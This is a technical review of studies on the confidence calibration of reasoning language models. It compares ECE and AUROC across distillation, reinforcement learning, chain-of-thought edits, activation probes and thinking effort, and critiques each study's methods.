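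R1-Distill-Qwen also rarely stated confidence below 55%. This has little effect on its calibration on TriviaQA, where it is usually right, but confidence that high would make it severely overconfident on a test where it was right one time in ten.

Most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of writing a longer chain. Qwen3 is the exception because it can answer with or without thinking. Its main figures are unreliable because of the duplicated results, but in a separate run, models chose a phrase such as "Highly likely", with no probability attached. In that run, Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.169 without thinking and 0.079 with it, while accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.2%. Writing the chain therefore seems to help by itself, and the group's further experiments on chains of thought support this. However, Qwen3 without thinking is an unusually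 weak baseline, with the worst ECE on TriviaQA (0.207) of the four standard baselines in the main test. If reasoning training made the non-thinking mode more overconfident, the gap between the modes would overstate the benefit of thinking.

### How much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy?

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models from successive stages of reasoning training. Their 32-billion-parameter series includes three models that Yoon and colleagues also tested. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the standard model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is from the same family and was trained to reason by distillation. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which Yoon and colleagues call OR1-Preview, is the distilled model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues asked each model for a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Each cell below gives accuracy, then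 ECE.

| Test | Standard | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 51.3%, 0.183 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 63.6%, 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many fields) | 31.2%, 0.446 | 48.1%, 0.352 | 50.4%, 0.298 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 42.7%, 0.472 | 73.3%, 0.152 | 84.7%, 0.074 |
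| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 6.8%, 0.624 |
| FreshQA (facts, including recent ones) | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 36.2%, 0.442 |

On the four reasoning tests, ECE falls at both steps. It also falls at both steps in a 14-billion-parameter series where the reinforcement learning used coding problems, which suggests the improvement carries over to subjects outside the training.

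Distillation seems to improve calibration mostly by raising accuracy. Adding accuracy to ECE, as before, gives an estimated average confidence on AIME of about 85% for the standard model and 90% for the distilled one. The distilled model was probably more confident, but it got nearly seven times as many problems right. By the same estimate, average confidence rose by about 4 points on GPQA-Diamond and 8 points on SuperGPQA.

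Reinforcement learning had a different effect. It raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA by only 1 to 2 points and lowered average confidence by about 3 points. On AIME, the Skywork model was less accurate than the distilled model it came from, but its estimated confidence was about 20 points lower, so its ECE improved. AUROC on AIME rose from 0.695 for the standard model to 0.813 after distillation and 0.928 after reinforcement learning.

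Zeng and colleagues do see a drawback in distillation. It often lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which they used to measure how well low confidence identifies wrong answers. On AIME this score dropped from 0.959 to 0.753, which they interpret as a sign that the remaining errors are harder to spot. But the score depends heavily on the error rate. If confidence carried no information, each model would score about its error rate, or 0.90 for the standard model and 0.34 for the distilled one. Relative to those baselines, the distilled model did much better, which agrees with the AUROC figures.

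The AIME results also show a fall in confident errors, if the estimate of 85% average confidence for the standard model is right. At least half of that model's answers must have had more than 70% confidence, because 100% confidence on fewer than half and 70% on the rest would average less than 85%. Fewer than 10% of its answers were right, so at least 40% of its answers were wrong with confidence above 70%. The distilled model's confident-error rate can't exceed its total error rate of 34%. It made fewer confident errors mainly because it made fewer errors, as in the invented example of Models A and B.

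More recent hybrid models show a similar pattern when researchers switch thinking on. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B answered 200 Chinese medical exam questions with an ECE of 0.184 without thinking and 0.066 with it, while accuracy rose from 72.5% to 87%. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, ECE fell from 0.106 to 0.088 and accuracy rose from 82% to 90.5%. These differences come from thinking rather than training. Estimated average confidence also rose, from 91% to 94% for Qwen and from 93% to 99% for DeepSeek. If the DeepSeek estimate is right, the model was confident in nearly all of its remaining errors.

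### Why the same distilled model looks better in one study and worse in another

Zeng and colleagues found that the distilled model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the standard one on SimpleQA and FreshQA. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite with the same two models on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. The studies agree on SuperGPQA, so they disagree only on factual questions.

The calibration advantage of reasoning models depends partly on how researchers ask for confidence. When Yoon and colleagues used the ten confidence bands, the expected calibration error of R1-Distill-Qwen was 0.087 lower than that of Qwen2.5-Instruct on TriviaQA and 0.102 lower on NonambigQA. When they asked for a plain probability, which is closer to the method of Zeng and colleagues, it was only 0.011 lower on TriviaQA and 0.006 higher on NonambigQA. Changing the format therefore removed most of the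 advantage, even though the questions were no harder.

The difference in sampling randomness is a less likely explanation. Yoon and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, while Zeng and colleagues sampled with some randomness. When Yoon and colleagues used the same amount of randomness as Zeng and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.070, still well below the standard model's 0.129.

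The two studies also cover different ranges of difficulty. The distilled model answered 73% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA but only 7% on SimpleQA, where its average confidence was still about 78%. When accuracy is that low, ECE is close to average confidence. Neither study used the ten bands on SimpleQA, so they don't show how much the format matters when nearly every answer is wrong.

Abstention complicates the comparison, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the standard 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, the distilled model 76 and the Skywork model 63. The standard model may have skipped the questions on which it would have done worst. So the researchers also looked at the questions that both the standard and the reasoning models answered:

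| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.4% | 0.591 | 77% |
| Distilled | 17.5% | 0.640 | 82% |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 0.600 | 77% |

Accuracy is almost the same across the three models, so the differences in ECE must come from confidence. Distillation added about 5 points of unjustified confidence, and reinforcement learning removed most of it. But all three models were overconfident by around 60 points, so the choice between them makes little difference on questions like these.

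The questions that only the reasoning models answered are more worrying. The distilled model answered more than 2,400 of these with about 75% confidence on average, but got 3.7% of them right. Answering them instead of abstaining almost certainly raised its confident-error rate, though the published figures don't show by how much.

Zeng and colleagues describe a "U-shaped" path in which calibration on factual questions gets worse with distillation and partly recovers with reinforcement learning. The evidence for the recovery is weak. In the 32-billion-parameter series, ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.702 to 0.624, but in the 14-billion-parameter series it fell only from 0.719 to 0.705. Yoon and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen and OR1-Preview, and found that reinforcement learning slightly raised ECE on both factual sets, from 0.042 to 0.052 and from 0.195 to 0.219. Those increases are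 small enough to be chance, but they don't support a recovery. OR1-Preview had the lower ECE on all four multiple-choice sets, however, so reinforcement learning helped on reasoning questions in both studies.

The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better on factual questions. On questions that both it and the standard DeepSeek-V3 answered, R1 had an accuracy of 34.6%, compared with 27.5% for V3, and an ECE of 0.317, compared with 0.496. Its estimated average confidence was also lower, at 66% compared with 77%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that model size matters, and Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size.

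Even this result depends on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues also tried asking the models for their confidence in a second message, after they had answered. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551, while DeepSeek-V3's barely moved, from 0.515 to 0.500, so the standard model was now the better calibrated of the two.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

The contrast between TriviaQA and SimpleQA fits a broader pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, covers eleven models, five of them marketed as reasoning models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

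Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model is 85% confident when it is 85% accurate, and its confidence changes half as much as its accuracy. On a harder test where it gets 65% right, it will be 75% confident, which is 10 points too high. On an easier test where it gets 95% right, it will be 90% confident, which is 5 points too low.

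The same test is easier for a reasoning model than for a standard one, and this difference in difficulty alone can make the reasoning model look less overconfident. LifeEval, a new test, varies the difficulty while keeping the task otherwise the same.

In LifeEval, the model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from American life tables. For a guess of age *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is

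P(within r years) = Σ (chance of reaching age i) × (chance of dying at age i)

where the sum runs over the ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*. A 20-year margin for a man of 80 is easy, and a one-year margin for a young adult is very hard. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would have. Averaged over the whole test, the best possible guesses would fall within the margin 56.8% of the time.

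| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The hard-easy slope measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means its confidence falls exactly as fast as its chance of success, and a slope of 1 means its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. When a question got 10 points harder, the chat models became about 7 points more overconfident and the reasoning models less than 2. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller chat model from Anthropic, had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence stayed at about 80% whether the margin was one year or twenty.

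Both groups scored close to the maximum, so higher accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE. This makes LifeEval stronger evidence on that point than AIME, where accuracy changed greatly. But LifeEval tests a fairly narrow skill. The uncertainty is about when someone will die, and a model that has learned roughly how mortality rises with age can calculate a good answer step by step. A model could do this well and still fail to detect when it has recalled a fact incorrectly or made a mistake in a proof.

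The groups are not well matched either. The chat models include Llama-3.1-8B, which is far smaller than any of the reasoning models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hybrid that can also think before answering. The difference is just as clear in the closest pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. ECE was 0.124 for V3 and 0.031 for R1, and the slope was 0.782 for V3 and 0.053 for R1. But these two models differ in both training and the length of the chain, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The three rates of confident error can't be calculated from LifeEval, because it scores each guess by its probability of being right rather than marking it right or wrong.

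Reasoning training does not guarantee good calibration on very hard questions. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the two reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and found much lower calibration errors than in any model previously tested on it. Those earlier models included other reasoning models, so part of the gap was between generations of reasoning models.

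## Where does a reasoning model's confidence come from?

A reasoning model's stated confidence depends partly on what it writes in its chain of thought. A chain that considers other answers and rejects them gives the model more evidence about its own answer than a chain that goes straight to one. Yoon and colleagues use this to explain why reasoning models are better calibrated, and tested it in three experiments. Other studies suggest that confidence also depends on the chain's wording and on how readily the model commits to an answer. They also suggest that a model's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states.

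### Stopping the chain early

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The researchers stopped its chain of thought at each token and had it give its answer and confidence. It always answered Cleisthenes, which is correct, but its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles as another candidate, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

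To test whether such changes improve calibration in general, Yoon and colleagues stopped every chain at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where stopping early has little effect on accuracy. Calibration improved steadily along the chain in all four reasoning models they tested, although the trend in ECE for Qwen3's thinking mode was not reliable. Most standard models showed no trend, and in the rest, calibration got worse. On NonambigQA, the standard models had their best Brier scores before they had written any of the chain.

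Accuracy rose a little along the chain, so some of the improvement in ECE may come from more correct answers. For GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA, each tenth of the chain raised accuracy by about 0.9 points and lowered ECE by 0.016, so accuracy could explain more than half of the change. But for EXAONE-Deep on NonambigQA, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points per tenth while ECE fell by the same 0.016, so nearly all of that improvement must come from the model lowering its confidence.

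The trend may have another cause. Reasoning models learn to answer after a long chain, so answering without one is unusual for them and may make them unusually overconfident. If so, part of their improvement comes from starting at an unusually poor level. For a standard model, a short chain or none is much more normal.

### Removing alternatives, hedges and talk about confidence

The second experiment tested which part of the chain matters. Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the same model give its answer and confidence after the edited text. One edit removed the final passage, in which the model assesses its own confidence. For the other two edits, GPT-4.1, a standard OpenAI model, rewrote the chains. One rewrite removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", and the other removed alternatives, backtracking and anything else that didn't directly support the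 final answer.

| Chain before the answer | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without talk about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

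Accuracy stayed within about 1 point of the original in all three edited versions, so the changes in ECE come from changes in confidence. Removing the passage about confidence made little difference. Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than having no chain.

GPT-4.1 received only the part of the chain before the passage about confidence, so the fairer baseline for both rewrites is probably the second row of the table, with an ECE of 0.063 on TriviaQA. Compared with that baseline, removing the alternatives still raises ECE considerably on both tests. But AUROC on NonambigQA rises slightly, from 0.718 to 0.728, so the model's ability to rank its answers there didn't clearly get worse.

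Removing the hedges made calibration worse but improved AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model now stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and its answers were generally right at 95% and generally wrong at 65%. A confidence of 65% is much too high for answers that are mostly wrong, and this overconfidence raises ECE but doesn't affect AUROC.

The model's use of only two levels, which Yoon and colleagues credit for the higher AUROC, can't fully explain it. Merging two neighbouring levels raises AUROC only if answers at the lower level were right more often than answers at the higher one. In this model's original output, accuracy closely tracked confidence above 60%, so merging those levels should have lowered AUROC. The model must have sorted its answers into the two levels better than it had ranked them before. Its original ranking may have been worse because it hedges even when it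 is right. In one published chain of thought, it correctly identifies the Order of the Elephant as Danish but writes several times that it isn't sure. Such hedges would lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike, which would reduce overconfidence but make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same chain shows why the rewriting doesn't isolate the effect of alternatives. The version without them also lacks the hedges and is about a quarter as long as the original. On both tests, removing hedges alone raised ECE from the second row's value by about half as much as removing the alternatives did. The effects may not simply add up, but some of the increase attributed to the loss of alternatives could come from the loss of hedges or from the shorter text.

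The rewriting also makes the chain one-sided, because it keeps only the points that favor the answer. A person who read such a summary would probably become more confident too. The result fits the idea that the model uses its chain as evidence, but it doesn't show that the original search for alternatives was a good test of the answer. The researchers checked 100 rewritten chains of each type to see whether the unwanted material was gone and the rest was faithful to the original. All 100 chains without alternatives passed, as did 91 of the 100 without hedges. A better control would shorten the chain by the same amount while keeping the alternatives, or remove the alternatives while keeping the hedges.

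### Showing standard models how to explore alternatives

If exploring alternatives improves calibration, standard models should benefit from it too. Yoon and colleagues prompted three standard models to reason like R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, using three of its reasoning chains as examples. The chains were for TriviaQA questions that weren't in the test.

| Standard model | TriviaQA ECE, without examples | TriviaQA ECE, with examples | NonambigQA ECE, without examples | NonambigQA ECE, with examples |
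|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.309 | 0.269 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.338 | 0.126 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.326 | 0.279 |

ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved in every case. GLM-4 improved by far the most, and its ECE on TriviaQA matched that of its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1. Since the weights didn't change, reasoning training can't be the only way to get the benefit.

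The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The models without examples answered in one message and assessed their confidence in a second, which gave worse calibration for GLM-4 than doing both at once. Compared with the ordinary one-message prompt, the examples still lowered ECE for all three models on both tests, but Qwen's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696. The experiment also didn't test three examples of ordinary, direct reasoning for comparison. The models may have copied the cautious tone of the examples as well as the habit of checking alternatives.

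The three experiments are good evidence that the text of the chain of thought affects stated confidence. They are weaker evidence about which part of the text is responsible, because alternatives, hedges and length usually change together.

### Phrases that go with high confidence

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for individual words and phrases that predict confidence. Their measure is answer-token probability. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each chain, read the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question, and took the probability of the option the model chose. They did this for six reasoning models and three standard ones on 21,500 questions, then fitted a regression of the form

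predicted confidence = Σ βⱼ × fⱼ

where fⱼ is how often phrase *j* appears in the chain, adjusted for the chain's length, and βⱼ is a learned weight. A positive weight means that the phrase tends to appear in chains with high confidence.

In R1-Distill-Llama, "wait" and "hmm" had positive weights, though they sound like signs of doubt. Some other expressions of doubt had negative weights, as one would expect. "Really stuck" had the most negative weight of any two-word phrase in R1-Distill-Qwen. "Perhaps" had one of the most negative weights of any single word in both models, even though the paper's discussion lists it among the words that raise confidence. The same phrase often had different effects in different models.

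Many of these weights may reflect the question rather than the wording. Phrases such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream" were associated with low confidence, presumably because they appear in mathematics problems, which are harder than many of the reading questions in the same regression.

To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases with the largest positive weights and, in a separate run, to use them. If the phrases cause overconfidence, avoiding them should lower ECE and using them should raise it. Avoiding them lowered ECE in seven of the nine models, but using them also lowered it in five of those seven. For Phi-4 mini, ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 when it avoided the phrases and to 0.132 when it used them, so in that model the extra instruction seems to matter more than the phrases.

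The largest calibration improvement in a reasoning model is also misleading. When R1-Distill-Llama avoided the phrases, its ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%. This contradicts Ozaki and colleagues' conclusion that suppressing the phrases calibrates models without hurting performance. The study shows that wording and confidence are correlated, but not that particular phrases make a model overconfident.

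### Settling on an answer before reasoning

A chain can't provide much evidence for an answer if the model has already settled on it and uses the chain only to justify it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, call this premature confidence. They also stopped chains at ten-percent steps. At each step they sampled several answers and recorded how many matched the answer the model gave after the full chain, which is a different measure from stated confidence. If agreement rises along the chain, the reasoning seems to contribute to the answer, but if agreement is high from the start, the model had probably already settled on its answer.

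The reasoning chains came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A chain counted as premature if the rank correlation between agreement and position in the chain was below 0.4. OpenAI's o3-mini then checked each chain for logical flaws.

| Test | Flaws per premature chain | Flaws per other chain |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
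| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on CSQA, moderate on LSAT and small on the other two. It also appears among CSQA chains with correct answers. With a slightly higher cut-off of 0.5, 12.5% of the premature chains in this group contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

The flaw counts depend on o3-mini's judgment, and at least one published example looks like a false alarm. The question is which idea a man called James would not like. The chain includes a statement that he would probably favor a "control model", and the final answer is "manual". Gai and colleagues treat this as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, but rejecting an option that James would favor is consistent with the question. They place this example in the most common category of flaw, so similar mistakes could affect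 the totals. Replacing o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that both models make.

The rest of a chain can still be useful for confidence after an early answer. In the chain about Cleisthenes, the answer was the same throughout, so agreement was high from the start and the chain would count as premature by this measure. But the later text changed how sure the model was, and Yoon and colleagues found that such changes improve calibration on factual questions. A model can recall a name immediately and then use the rest of the chain to check it.

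Gai and colleagues also studied how premature confidence develops during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded correct answers. At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When they asked one such version to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, with 169 flaws in its reasoning. A version that had kept reasoning solved 98, with 2 flaws. The first version's written reasoning seems to have had little to do with how it reached its answers, although it may also have done worse because it was asked to do something it had stopped doing in training.

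They then changed the training to discourage early commitment. At six evenly spaced points from 0% to 100% of the chain, they measured how often the model gave the correct answer, and calculated

score = 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

where c₁ to c₆ are the shares of correct answers. Training subtracts a multiple of this score from the usual signal, so a lower score is better. A chain whose share rises evenly from 0 to 1 scores −0.7, and one that gives the correct answer from the start scores 0. On a hard version of Countdown, this raised accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1% and lowered the share of chains with flaws from 93.5% to 45.5%. Accuracy still rose by 24 points when the change applied only to chains with correct answers, so the gain doesn't come only from partial credit for failed attempts. On an easier version, accuracy rose by just 2.2 points.

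However, a chain scores 0 both when it is right from the start and when it never gives the correct answer. Gai and colleagues report that premature confidence increases with difficulty, but on very hard puzzles a score near 0 could mean that the model keeps failing. They also found more early agreement in larger base models on chemistry questions, even among correct answers, but larger models may be able to answer more of these questions without working them out. The experiments show that encouraging gradual progress can improve reasoning, but they measured accuracy and flaws, not whether the model's stated confidence became more accurate.

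### Stated confidence as a decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks whether stated confidence is an estimate of being right at all. The alternative is that it reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model answers a question and states its confidence without knowing that another task will follow. It then sees its answer again, along with its chain if it is a reasoning model, and either commits to the answer or abstains. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, calculated how well the earlier confidence predicted each outcome:

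gap = AUROC for commit or abstain − AUROC for right or wrong

A positive gap means that confidence predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness. Across four reasoning models and four tests, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. The median for four standard models on two tests was 0.13, which was not significantly different. By this measure, reasoning training hasn't made stated confidence reflect correctness more than the model's commitment to its decision.

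However, a gap can arise even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 60%, and is right exactly that often. If it abstains whenever its confidence is 60%, its confidence predicts the decision to abstain perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because many answers at 60% are right and some at 90% are wrong. The gap is 0.30, larger than the median gap Kumaran found.

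To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token probability could account for and checked what the remainder predicted. In the standard models, the remainder predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). This is much better evidence that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of being right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability did, but improved predictions of abstention in all four models tested.

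The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because their answer-token probabilities are a poor guide to correctness after a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence was the better guide in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. When he removed the effects of token probability and of whether the answer was right, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But it would also keep that power in the invented example, where confidence is perfectly calibrated, because even among the right answers the model would commit to those with 90% confidence and abstain on those with 60%.

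Kumaran also trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B with thinking switched off. Just after the model answered, but before it was asked to commit or abstain, a probe could predict its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated patterns of activation. Kumaran then took a pattern associated with low stated confidence and removed what it shared with low token probability. When he shifted the activations towards what remained, the model abstained more often. This is direct evidence that something related to stated confidence affects the decision, though it comes from a single model that was not reasoning at length.

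### What a probe can read before the answer

If stated confidence partly reflects a model's commitment to its answer, the model's activations may contain a better estimate of whether that answer is right. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such an estimate in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished its chain of thought.

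For training, they used each model's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They chose which layer of the network to read by using separate TriviaQA questions, and the best results came from around 60% of the way through the network. They then tested the probe on 1,000 new questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from each of three other factual tests, with ten chains per question. The probe had no training on the other three tests. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

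| Test | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models and all four tests, the probe had an ECE 5 to 38 times lower than stated confidence did. Its AUROC was also higher in every case, so the probe did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount.

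Some of the difference in ECE comes from an uneven comparison. The probe learned from thousands of marked answers, while the model stated its confidence with no such feedback. Xi and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each stated confidence with the share of TriviaQA answers at that confidence that were right. This lowered ECE on TriviaQA to 0.013, as good as the probe's. The probe's advantage is clearer on the other three tests, where its ECE averaged about 0.06, compared with 0.274 for the corrected numbers. The correction also can't improve how well the numbers rank right answers above wrong ones.

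How a model is asked for its confidence probably matters too. The researchers asked for a number from 1 to 100, which gave poor calibration in tests by Yoon and colleagues. A better prompt might therefore have closed part of the gap, at least on easier questions.

The probe mostly identifies which questions the model can answer, and is much worse at identifying which of several answers to the same question is right. When a model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, the probe's AUROC among those answers was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. When tested on a set of mathematics problems instead of factual questions, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

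### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

Someone who sees only a model's text can't use a probe, so Xi and colleagues trained models to state the probe's estimate themselves. They generated 20 chains per TriviaQA question and replaced the confidence stated in each chain with the probe's score. For example, Qwen3-14B had answered with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer was Glasgow, and the probe gave York a score of 66%, so they changed the 85 to 66 and kept the rest of the text. They used another model to remove chains whose tone no longer matched the number, then trained the base version of the model that had written the chains on 10,000 of those remaining.

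The resulting Qwen model had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA, down from 0.178, and an average of 0.113 on the other three factual tests, down from 0.542. Training on the same type of chain with the original confidence numbers left the average at 0.522, so the new numbers account for nearly all of the improvement. Accuracy rose about 2 points whether or not the researchers changed the numbers. This shows that the original model could have stated its confidence better, since a model from the same family learned to give much better numbers after similar reasoning.

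The probe's scores were better training targets than the model's measured accuracy on each question. Measured accuracy was the more precise label, but a model trained on it had an average ECE of 0.227 on the other three tests, twice that of the model trained on the probe's scores. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they reflect information already present in the model's activations. They think measured accuracy also includes differences between questions that the activations don't capture, which a model can only memorize. In support, they report that the trained models reproduced the ranking in the probe's labels more closely than the ranking in measured accuracy. Training the final confidence number directly against whether the answer is right gave a slightly higher ECE of 0.125 but a better AUROC, so this improvement doesn't require a probe.

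Neither the probe nor the trained model solves the problem of consistent errors. In a multiple-choice test that varied the order of the options, Qwen3-14B in some cases chose the same wrong answer every time. All the confidence measures stayed high in these cases, averaging from 0.65 to 0.89, with the probe at 0.67. A score of 0.67 would fall below a 90% threshold, but it still implies that the wrong answer is about twice as likely to be right as wrong.

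## Does thinking for longer make wrong answers more confident?

Thinking for longer often makes a model more confident in its answers, including the ones that stay wrong. Calibration can still improve if the extra thinking raises accuracy more than confidence, which is common on reasoning problems. Calibration can get worse on questions about obscure facts, where more thinking adds few right answers. The most useful tests keep a model's weights fixed and change only how much reasoning it writes, so differences in training don't affect the comparison.

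### Three levels of effort

Mei and colleagues had four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) state their confidence on five sets of questions. The models were fairly well calibrated on ARC-Challenge (school science) and on parts of MMLU, where they got most answers right, but poorly calibrated on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps). On these last three sets, their confidence was typically above 85%.

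Confidence changed little with difficulty. If a model always stated the same confidence and was overconfident on every test, its accuracy and ECE would correlate at exactly −1 across the tests. Gemini's correlation was −1 after rounding. Claude's was the weakest of the four at −0.69, so its confidence followed its accuracy better than the others'.

Mei and colleagues could also control how much o3-mini and Claude thought. They used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings for o3-mini, estimated how many tokens each one allowed, and gave Claude matching budgets. On average, both accuracy and calibration improved with more thinking. This fits poorly with their conclusion in the abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

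The results behind the average differ by test. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives an estimated rise in average confidence of about 5 points. Accuracy rose twice as much, so calibration improved. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither measure changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more, so confidence must have increased considerably with little to justify it.

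Other models also gain little accuracy on factual questions from longer thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tests 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA and on FRAMES, where questions require combining several facts. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, which used more than twice as many reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but no more at 2,048. The study did not measure confidence, but it suggests that the plateau on SimpleQA is not specific to o3-mini and Claude. Longer thinking is unlikely to produce a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's date of birth.

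Mei and colleagues also found that at higher effort, more answers had a confidence of 85% or above, but accuracy fell in some of the top confidence groups, such as answers at 90% to 95%. A fall in one group is hard to interpret because weak answers may have moved up from a lower group, or the best answers may have moved into the group above. The SimpleQA result is better evidence because it covers every answer in the test.

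### Questions that stay wrong at every level

Mei and colleagues selected the questions that a model had answered incorrectly at all three levels of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude.

This is the clearest evidence in the study that longer thinking can increase confidence in errors. However, the selection leaves out every error that longer thinking corrected. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong at low effort, 24 of them with at least 90% confidence. At high effort it corrects 15 of the 40 errors, including 9 of the confident ones, and makes no new ones. Confident errors rise from 15 to 20 among the 25 questions it still gets wrong, but fall from 24 to 20 across all 100.

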